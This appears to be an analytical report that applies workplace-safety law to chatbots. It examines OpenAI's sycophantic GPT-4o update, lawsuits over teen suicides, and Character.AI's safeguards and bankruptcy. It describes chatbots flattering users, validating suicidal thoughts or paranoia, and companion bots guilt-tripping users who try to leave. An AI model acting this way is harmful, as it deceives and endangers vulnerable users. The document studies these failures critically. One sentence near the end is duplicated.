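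Enforcement at East London may have produced a document without giving staff much relief. In July 2026 the union complained to HSE again, alleging that the university had not followed the regulator's advice and had not updated its stress risk assessment since 2022. In the university's own 2025 survey, 46% of academics agreed that their workload was reasonable, and in one school 34% did. The union also says that a workload model from 2022 added the equivalent of seven working days a year to staff workloads. Times Higher Education's *UEL reported to health and safety watchdog over workload concerns* (2026) reports the complaint and quotes the university as saying that it takes staff wellbeing very seriously and is continuously improving.

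Research for HSE suggests that these problems extend beyond universities. Business Quarter's *HSE targets prevention of work-related stress* (2026) reports that HSE's OSCAR programme, which combined evidence reviews with interviews, found that employers rely too heavily on measures they introduce after someone is already struggling. The researchers recommend connecting each measure to a hazard in the risk assessment, which is what the Management Standards were meant to achieve in 2004. WorkNest reports that Andrew Kingscott, an HSE principal inspector, told a safety conference that the standards had fallen short in reducing the number of cases.

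This evidence doesn't show whether the duty itself is weak or is just weakly enforced. Comparisons between countries are better suited to that. The European Union's safety agency surveys workplaces about how they manage psychosocial risks, and researchers can use the survey, called ESENER, to compare countries that have specific laws with countries that don't. But managers' answers are mostly evidence about procedures. To learn whether Sweden's detailed 2015 provisions or Danish inspections made workers healthier, researchers would also need to track workers' health over time, ideally comparing them with similar workers who were not yet covered by the rules or whose workplaces had not yet been inspected.

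### A chatbot duty based on self-assessment

If a law required chatbot companies to assess their own risks and left the rest to guidance, most large companies would probably produce an assessment but, judging by Britain's experience, some would largely ignore it. A deployer could repeat Birmingham's mistake by concluding that its users were fine because few of them complained or clicked on a helpline link. It might also prefer offering a helpline to changing the chatbot, as British employers have preferred offering counselling to reducing workloads.

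Self-assessment would be harder for chatbots. Under the Management Standards, employers ask employees whether they can cope, which works reasonably well for overwork because people usually know when they are overworked. A user whose chatbot confirms a delusion may see no problem, so the most dangerous version could score best in a satisfaction survey. A deployer would therefore have to examine conversations and test the product.

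HSE's threshold for investigating would also work badly for chatbots, because their users have no colleagues or union to help them show that several people are affected. Asking a bereaved parent to complain to the company first and wait for a reply would waste time. A regulator should be able to investigate after a single credible report, then use the company's records to find out whether other users were affected.

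The law should also require companies to report any suicide or serious self-harm they learn of that may involve their product, without first deciding what caused it. The regulator would need to record chatbot cases as a separate category from the start, or in 20 years it might not know how often it had acted on them.

A chatbot duty should be easier to evaluate than Britain's stress duty has been, because a company can introduce a safeguard for some users before others and compare how often the chatbot gives dangerous replies to each group. This comparison would measure exposure to a hazard rather than illness. The company might also publish only flattering results, so the regulator should see the plan for the comparison before it starts.

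## The GPT-4o update: how a chatbot hazard was missed

Chatbot companies already compare versions of a product on small groups of users before a full release. In April 2025 one of these comparisons misled OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Users who tried an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update to everyone but began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic.

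In safety law terms, OpenAI had failed to identify a hazard. It followed its process for checking new models, but none of its checks tested for sycophancy, which people at the company had been discussing for some time. The main evidence is two explanations OpenAI published within about a week of the launch. They are unusually frank, but OpenAI chose what to include, and a safety inspector would also have asked to see the test results.

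### How users' approval became a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two accounts, describes how the company updates a model. OpenAI starts with a model that can already produce fluent text and trains it on ideal responses written by people or other models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's eventual behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

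The April update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT he is about to resign because his colleagues are laughing at him. One reply suggests he sleep on it, and another praises his courage. He will probably prefer the praise, and if millions of users rate replies the same way, training on those ratings will teach the model to flatter.

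*Technological folie à deux* calls this problem "proxy failure". The company wants replies that are good for people but trains the model on a rating that only partly measures this. A rating the man gives within seconds can't show whether he regretted resigning. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account includes an estimate of how much each change contributed.

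### Tests that passed and testers who were uneasy

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the new version's personality and its skills, such as maths and coding, with generally good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then tried the model on a small number of users, in an "A/B test", and looked at ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use.

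Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was particularly bad at finding this hazard because flattery improves the scores the test collects, so a more flattering version would look like a success. The University of Birmingham made a similar mistake about stress when it relied on data about absences and counselling. OpenAI at least had people saying that something was wrong.

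The company had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and later said this was the wrong call. The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because testers probably dislike something about most new versions, and a company that stopped for every vague objection would release very little.

Even so, a short delay looks reasonably practicable, as safety law uses the phrase. The previous version of GPT-4o was still running, so nobody would have lost the service while OpenAI investigated. OpenAI could have looked into the testers' unease by asking them which replies felt wrong, collecting examples and turning these into a test.

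### Five days from launch to rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched early feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users and also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes a model that endorsed harmful statements.

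Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This was a stopgap that left the faulty training in place. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Five days is very fast by the standards of workplace safety, where a contested improvement notice can take two years to resolve. No regulator could have investigated in that time. But OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users, so the update exposed more people in a few days than any employer could.

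Those users also had little chance to protect themselves. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and it disclosed too little in its release notes. A mother who noticed that her son had become oddly sure of himself that weekend would have had no reason to suspect a software update. Neither account gives the number of people the update harmed, if any. That gap would seriously weaken a civil claim, but not a prosecution for a risk-based offence.

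OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for stopping a launch. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This fits the workplace rule that an employer must review its controls before a change that could create new risks.

### Retiring a model that people were attached to

The restored GPT-4o remained popular. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a new default model, GPT-5, and users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, they valued its conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency for everyday tasks and personal support. OpenAI brought the model back after some paying subscribers complained.

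On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over personality, and that only 0.1% of daily users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, still chose GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* reports that one Reddit user called for petitions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others tried to build their own versions.

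These reactions show attachment, but they don't show how many people suffered. The same petition would attract both users who wanted the model for creative writing, who may simply have been annoyed, and users who talked to it every night about their loneliness. A safety regulator would worry about the second group.

The second removal was better change management than the first. Users had 15 days' notice, an explanation and settings that let them make a newer model friendlier. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would be "frustrating" for some people, but offered no support to anyone who would find it worse than that. An employer that knew from an earlier attempt how staff would react to a change would be expected to plan for the most distressed of them.

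### Small percentages of 800 million people

In October 2025, while announcing new safeguards, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the same figure that the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* uses to convert the first two percentages.

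| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. It then measured how often the signs appeared in real use. The company called the results an initial analysis and warned that they could change substantially. Some of the flagged conversations are false alarms. The categories also overlap, so adding the estimates together would count some people twice.

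The figures describe people who showed signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT had harmed. Many of them would have been unwell even if they had never used it, and some may have found it helpful. The estimates are also more than a year old, and ChatGPT's models have changed several times since.

Still, rates like these are awkward for a duty that legislators wrote with single workplaces in mind. At a rate of 0.15%, an employer with 670 staff would expect about one such person in a typical week, and a manager could sit down with them. OpenAI would have 1.2 million such people to deal with. A safeguard that worked for 99% of them would still fail 12,000 every week, and no inspectorate could look into each failure.

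Finding the right people is difficult too. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and about 8 million by mistake, so nearly nine in ten flagged users would have shown no signs of suicidal planning. That might be acceptable if the company only showed them a helpline number, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police or closing their accounts.

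The size of the user base also makes it unclear what "likely" means in the test of what is reasonably practicable. A deployer could say that the risk to any one user in a given week is tiny. A regulator could answer that, across all users, somebody will almost certainly be in danger tonight. The two ways of counting rarely lead to different precautions in an office of 50 people, but they could for a chatbot, so a law would have to say which one applies. Counting across all users makes more sense because the company's single decision about the model affects all of them.

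Writing a test for sycophancy costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or 800 million, so a large deployer would struggle to argue that the expense was grossly disproportionate. With so many users, it would also be more practical for the regulator to judge the product than to follow up individual cases.

### What the evidence supports on dependence and delusions

OpenAI had reason to study emotional reliance before the update. *Technological folie à deux* cites two studies from OpenAI and MIT, one of them a randomised trial, that linked heavy chatbot use to more loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence. A subset of the most isolated participants accounted for these results. An average across all users could therefore look reassuring while a small group got worse.

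The association doesn't show whether chatbots made these people lonely, lonely people talk to chatbots more, or both. Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assign, and people who choose to talk for hours may differ from other users in many ways.

Users' own accounts suggest that some people experience dependence as something they can't stop. In the 2,428 Reddit posts that Zhu and colleagues collected, difficulties with self-control were the largest group of themes, ahead of worries about AI escaping human control, though the choice of forums made this result likely.

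Delusions need a different explanation, because a single flattering reply is unlikely to convince anyone that they are being followed. *Technological folie à deux* takes its name from a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. It proposes that a chatbot and its user can do something similar:

1. The user mentions a suspicion, perhaps that colleagues are whispering about him.
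2. The chatbot, whose training has rewarded agreement, treats the suspicion as reasonable.
3. The user takes this as independent confirmation from something knowledgeable and becomes more certain.
4. His next messages are more certain too, and the chatbot adapts its replies to them.

Meanwhile he may come to trust the chatbot more and see less of the people who might disagree with him. The loop would be most dangerous for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

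To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, played both the user and the chatbot. They varied the simulated users' paranoia and told the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, from inquisitive to openly paranoid. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This is reasonable evidence that the model adapts to a paranoid conversation, but it can't show that a person would. It also doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would begin responding in a paranoid way, because the researchers dictated the chatbot's manner.

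A much larger simulation gives some idea of how often models respond badly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues turned their 18 real cases into 2,160 scenarios and ran them on four models, including GPT-5. About 37% of the graded replies made harm more likely and 53% made it less likely. However, another language model graded each reply without the earlier conversation, so the grading could miss gradual reinforcement, which is what it most needed to detect. The simulated users' symptoms also worsened according to a plan, so the study tested how models respond to deterioration, not whether they cause it.

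There is little evidence from real patients. *Technological folie à deux* reports that two of its researchers have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics, but it acknowledges that causation is difficult to infer from individual reports. A better study would follow people at risk of psychosis over several months, record how they use chatbots and compare those whose chatbot challenges false beliefs with those whose chatbot does not.

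The hazard is fairly well established, since several models have reinforced dangerous beliefs in tests, but nobody yet knows how much illness it causes. A safety regulator could act on that evidence. It would also have good reason to distrust a company's ordinary tests. Many use short, fixed conversations, whereas real ones can last for days, and content filters screen for openly harmful statements, not for a belief that grows slightly stronger with each reply.

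### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that version of GPT-4o can't have contributed to his death. His family sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, also lists failure to warn and deceptive business practices.

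The family alleges that ChatGPT coached their son towards suicide. They also make an argument a safety inspector would recognise, that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, a stronger control was available and the company was using it to manage a different risk.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Raine's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed misuse, because its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of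 information, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide*.

These points could matter a lot in a civil court but would help OpenAI less under a workplace duty. More than 100 referrals suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and that the company kept relying on one of the weakest controls, advice to the user. The terms of use are a weaker control still, since few teenagers read them and a person in crisis is unlikely to follow them. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts might be a reason for more care, much as the air force technician's personal problems were in Comcare's investigation. None of this would establish a breach, and OpenAI could still argue that a stricter block would have cut other distressed users off from conversations that were helping them.

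The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), made on 3 February, grouped 12 lawsuits about ChatGPT, including Raine, into one proceeding in San Francisco. It also paused the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported the grouping, but Raine's father opposed it. In their petition, other plaintiffs listed the features they considered dangerous: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep talking and constant availability.

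Not every claim has joined that proceeding. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit over two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The California group was still growing in October, 18 months after Raine died. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits that the lawyers expected to join it, and eight suits that state attorneys general filed in their own states' courts. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. This accusation avoids some of the difficulty of proving what caused a particular death, but it concerns what the company told the public more than how it designed the model.

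### The hazard register OpenAI could have written

A hazard register is a working list of what could go wrong, who could be hurt and what the business will do about it. The register below is what a safety regulator might have expected OpenAI to have the day before it launched the April 2025 update. "Foreseeable" means OpenAI knew about the hazard or ought reasonably to have known.

| Hazard | Who could be harmed, and how | What was known before launch | Control to expect before launch | Foreseeable? |
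|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model agrees too readily because training rewards a thumbs-up | Angry, distressed or impulsive users, who may act on bad ideas | OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its own behaviour guidelines discouraged it | Give ratings less weight, and stop the launch if the model fails a sycophancy test | Yes |
| The model validates suicidal thoughts | Users in crisis | OpenAI already tested answers about suicide, and a family had sued Character.AI over a death in 2024 | Test long conversations as well as single questions | Yes |
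| Users become emotionally dependent | Isolated people who use ChatGPT heavily | OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance | Include reliance in launch tests, and examine heavy users separately | Yes |
| The model confirms delusions | People with psychosis or mania, and those around them | A companion chatbot had encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen | Simulate beliefs that strengthen over many turns | Yes, though its frequency was unknown |
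| Memory carries a false belief into later conversations | The same people, over a longer period | The update changed how the model used memory | Compare results with memory on and off | Partly |
| Changes that seem harmless individually combine badly | Potentially all users | OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately | Test the combined model for side effects, and add changes in stages | The need for a test, yes; this result, probably not |
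| The model's personality changes suddenly | Users who are attached to it | Users of the companion app Replika had reported distress when it changed | Announce the change, and keep the old version available for a time | Yes |

The entries would not all deserve the same attention. Sycophancy would affect the most people but usually do little damage, while encouragement of suicide would be much rarer but could be fatal. An assessor would also have to consider the entries together, since a model's agreeableness, its long memory and a user's isolation are more dangerous in combination than any one of them is alone.

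OpenAI could reasonably object that this register benefits from hindsight. In its second account it wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" had been less visible even a year earlier, and that tests can't predict every problem. The first point might have excused the company in early 2024, but it is less persuasive for April 2025, when OpenAI already had staff studying emotional reliance. It's true that tests couldn't have predicted how the changes would combine, but a company can check whether a model has become sycophantic without predicting exactly how that will happen.

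Some of the controls could also cause harm. Zhu and colleagues point to evidence that abrupt refusals can distress users, so a model that ended every conversation about suicide might leave someone feeling rejected when they most need support. The register would need to include that risk too.

Recording all this in the register would not have been enough to stop the update. The testers' concerns reached the decision-makers, who launched anyway because the measurements looked good. For the register to have made a difference, OpenAI would have had to pass a test for each serious entry before release, and someone would have needed the authority to block the release even when the A/B results were excellent.

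## Character.AI: from lawsuits to a ban on minors and bankruptcy

In November 2025 Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters, two years after the first known death that a family has blamed on the product. In between, the company had mostly added weaker safeguards, several of them just after someone sued. Less than a year after the ban, it filed for bankruptcy. Unlike the earlier cases, the bankruptcy raises the question of who owes a safety duty, and who pays for past harm, when the company runs out of money.

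### Friends, lovers and therapists

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Users invent characters with distinct personalities and publish them for other people to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Users wrote most of the characters, but the company supplied the model behind them and decided what any character could do, so it would have struggled to argue that somebody else controlled the risk.

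A character stays in its role, answers at any hour and doesn't get bored. Some characters also made promises the company couldn't keep. When two consumer groups tested the characters, one character posing as a therapist wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The company stored the chats and later offered them for sale.

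According to company filings described in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, about 12 million people, including at least 2 million children, were using Character.AI each month by October 2026, and users spent about two hours a day on it. A workplace assessor looking at the duration and frequency of exposure would consider two hours a day high.

### The Garcia suit and the free-speech defence

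Sewell Setzer III, the Florida 14-year-old whose death Fraser and colleagues cite, began using Character.AI in 2023. He became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones* and told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had recently licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders. She claimed negligence, wrongful death and deceptive practices, and argued that the app was a defective product that lacked adequate warnings.

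The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed suicides on songs and games, and the company argued that its users similarly had a right to receive its characters' messages. If that is correct, a family could rarely win damages over a chatbot's words, however harmful.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she would not yet hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas in the conversations.

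No court considered the question further in this case. In January 2026, Garcia and families in Texas, Colorado and New York agreed to settle with the company and Google on undisclosed terms. Other companies can therefore still raise the free-speech defence.

Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas would matter to any American regulator with powers like an Australian inspector's. An order to check ages or test long conversations concerns design. An order that no character may agree with a user who feels hopeless is much closer to controlling content, and a company would have a better chance of overturning it. A free-speech defence would be weaker in Australia, where the constitution implies only a freedom of political communication.

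Other suits alleged a wider range of harms. Two Texas families sued in December 2024, one of them over a 17-year-old with autism. Three more families sued in September 2025. One of these suits concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Kentucky sued in January 2026, and its Attorney General's *Complaint* names both founders as defendants alongside the company. A larger group of states has since accused the company of marketing the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). All of these claims are allegations, and the families settled their suits without a trial.

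### Warnings first, elimination last

The table dates the company's main safety measures from Peralta's death, the earliest that a family has publicly linked to the app.

| Measure | Type of control | Time since the first known death |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in each chat that characters' statements are made up | Warning | In place before it |
| October 2024: pop-up pointing users who mention self-harm to a helpline, a stronger disclaimer and an alert after an hour's use | Warning | 11 months |
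| December 2024: separate model for teenagers, with stricter filters | Redesign | 13 months |
| March 2025: weekly email telling parents how long a child spent on the app and with which characters | Warning, addressed to parents | 16 months |
| November 2025: no open-ended chat for under-18s, with age checks | Elimination, for users the company identifies as minors | 24 months |
| 2026: more help for users who mention self-harm, and closer monitoring of conversations | Warning and redesign | More than two years |

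This is close to the reverse of the order a safety inspector would expect. The timing also suggests that the lawsuits mattered. The company announced the October 2024 measures on the day Garcia sued, the teenage model three days after the Texas suit, and the ban six weeks after the September 2025 suits. Building a new model takes more than three days, so some of this work must have begun earlier, but the suits may well have affected when the company finished and announced it.

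Character.AI knew of Setzer's death by October 2024, and its ban on minors came 13 months later. Measuring the delay from Peralta's death is a little unfair, since the company may not have known about it until her family sued.

It is also generous to call the ban "elimination", because the company kept open-ended chat for adults and used age checks to keep children away from it. That is closer to putting a fence around a machine than removing it. A teenager who passes as 18 is exposed to everything an adult is. The 2 million children still on the platform don't prove that the age checks failed, though, because under-18s could keep using other features. Giella reports that when the company announced the ban, it described its approach as in many respects "more conservative than our peers", which was a reasonable claim at the time.

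### What a notice could have required

An inspector with Australian powers could have acted at several points without proving that the app had caused a death.

The earliest point at which an inspector could have acted was the middle of 2023. That March, a Belgian newspaper had reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a character on Chai, a rival app. Character.AI was accepting American users from the age of 13. An inspector could have opened an account as a 13-year-old and held a few dozen long conversations about loneliness and suicide. If the characters stayed in role or encouraged despair, the transcripts could have supported an improvement notice. The notice might have given the company two months to make characters drop their role when a user seemed suicidal, test this over long conversations and check ages. The company would have received the notice several months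 before Peralta died and more than a year before it introduced the helpline pop-up.

That would have required a regulator to examine a fairly new app before anyone complained, which seems unlikely given workplace regulators' record. A regulator could more realistically have acted in November 2024. By then, Garcia's complaint had quoted her son's conversations, and the regulator could have ordered the company to preserve its logs and hand over a sample of other teenagers' chats. If these showed the same pattern, it could have issued a prohibition notice suspending open-ended chat for accounts registered to minors until a new version passed independent tests. Children would have had this protection about a year before the ban.

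By the end of April 2025 the case for a notice was even stronger. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, had tested Character.AI and two other companion services with researchers at Stanford, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use such companions. The ban on minors came seven months later. In August Texas began investigating whether Character.AI was misleading children with AI mental health services, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. An investigation can end in penalties, but it doesn't change the product while it is under way.

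Nobody can know whether any of these notices would have saved a life if an American regulator with the same powers had issued them.

### The companion is what the user came for

One objection to a workplace-style duty is that many users want the attachment a regulator would treat as a hazard. There is also some good evidence that companion chatbots help them.

The best experiments are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues. De Freitas, who led the team, is a Harvard researcher, not the Character.AI co-founder with the same surname. The team assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, or doing something else, such as watching YouTube. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the human conversation did, and more than YouTube. In another experiment, people who talked to a companion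 every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. Feeling heard explained much of the effect.

However, a week is a short time, and people who feel better after a conversation could still become more isolated over a year. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 participants either to talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day or to play word games. After 21 days, they found no significant difference in social health between the groups. This is somewhat reassuring about harm, although the lack of a clear benefit is disappointing. Ten minutes a day is also far below Character.AI's two hours.

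The most striking claim of benefit comes from the study with the weakest design. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, and people whom the app had harmed may have stopped using it before the survey. Still, a regulator that closed every companion app after one death could remove something that keeps other people alive.

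Safety law has long dealt with this kind of problem, because plenty of useful work is dangerous. A fire service can't eliminate fires, so it must minimise the risk to its crews. A business must also minimise risk when its customers want the dangerous thing. People visit theme parks for the thrill, but in 2020 a Queensland court fined Ardent Leisure A$3.6 million after four visitors died on a river-rapids ride at Dreamworld. The ride had no device to stop it automatically when the water level fell, and adding one would not have made it less fun.

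Some of a companion app's dangers look easy to remove while keeping the company that users want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. One of the six apps never used such tactics, so a companion evidently doesn't need them. Characters could likewise stop claiming to be therapists. Users would lose very little, although companies might lose some revenue, including from advertisements, which Character.AI had begun showing in mid-2025.

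Other dangers are harder to separate from the benefits. If people benefit because they feel heard, a character that constantly challenges them won't help. But a character can listen without agreeing. It can take a woman's despair seriously without accepting that her family would be better off without her. Some attachment will remain however well the company designs the app, and a duty limited to what is reasonably practicable would allow it, as long as the company had done what it could about the rest.

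That mostly answers the objection for adults. An adult who understands the product and wants a long relationship with it has a good claim to be left alone. Children have a weaker claim, and the company has shown that it was practicable to stop offering them open-ended chat.

 Children have a weaker claim, and the company itself has shown that it was practicable to stop offering them open-ended chat.

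### When a companion disappears

Removing a companion can hurt people too. In February 2023 Replika stopped its chatbots from flirting, and some users who had formed romantic attachments became distressed, according to *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and that they mourned the old one.

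*Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) surveyed 58 people who were using the companion app Soulmate when it shut down completely. Some described it as losing a person, while others cared much less. The survey shows that a company planning a closure should expect some users to grieve, but it can't show how common grief is, because the sample is small and volunteers may have been unusually attached.

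Character.AI handled the ban on minors fairly well by this standard. It gave almost four weeks' notice and at first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit until the ban took effect. A workplace regulator might still have asked what the company did for the teenagers who were most attached to its chatbots.

The bankruptcy raised a similar worry for everyone else. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users on 12 October that it would wind down the platform, perhaps within two months, if no suitable buyer appeared. It linked to support resources and explained how to export data. But the only advance notice it said it intended to give was to subscribers, about changes to paid features, so even free users who talked to the same character every night had no assurance of a warning.

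### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Lawsuits contributed to the company's collapse but probably didn't cause it alone. KQED reports that its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and investors' concern about litigation in a sworn declaration. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. However, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the filings indicate the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

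The figures support that. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports Koebler's finding that the company spent US$10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded US$5.3 million. To save money, the company cut staff and replaced its own models with cheaper ones it adapted from openly available models. Under workplace rules, that change would have called for a review of the controls.

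The company then put its platform up for auction, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to registered minors. In late November, 42 attorneys general objected. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the chats covered subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and the buyer would not have had to follow the company's privacy policy or delete data on request. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that an earlier draft contract had left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted.

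Two details in the objection matter for safety as well as privacy. The data included risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged, so it had some means of identifying people who might need more protection. An inspector would ask early on what the company did with those scores. The company had also told bidders, but not the court, the states or users, about its safety failures.

The winning bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed only on 13 November. Its opening deal was worth US$10 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Its final bid was more than US$32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney agreed to pay another US$20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI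 promised that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. Adults' chats would transfer so that those users could keep their characters and histories. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had a right to the data. That would protect privacy, but a company losing US$8–9 million a month might close during a long pause. The users who most want their chats kept private may also be most upset to lose the character they confided in.

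### Who owes the duty after insolvency?

A preventive duty survives bankruptcy better than a claim for compensation. American companies must keep obeying state law while they operate in bankruptcy, and regulators can generally continue to enforce safety rules against them. Most private lawsuits against a company stop automatically when it files for bankruptcy.

Character.AI owed more than US$50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bid included US$24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). With Disney's payment, the two sales would raise about US$45 million in cash. Secured lenders and bankruptcy lawyers are usually paid before people with injury claims, so any money for the families would come from what is left. The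 early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't explain how the company would treat the lawsuits against it.

The company sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so the buyer may owe these families nothing. A user whose injury becomes apparent in 2027 might have to pursue the founders, Google or an insurer instead. An injured worker in Australia is usually better off, because employers must have workers' compensation cover and the worker can still claim after the employer fails. A chatbot law could similarly require deployers to carry insurance.

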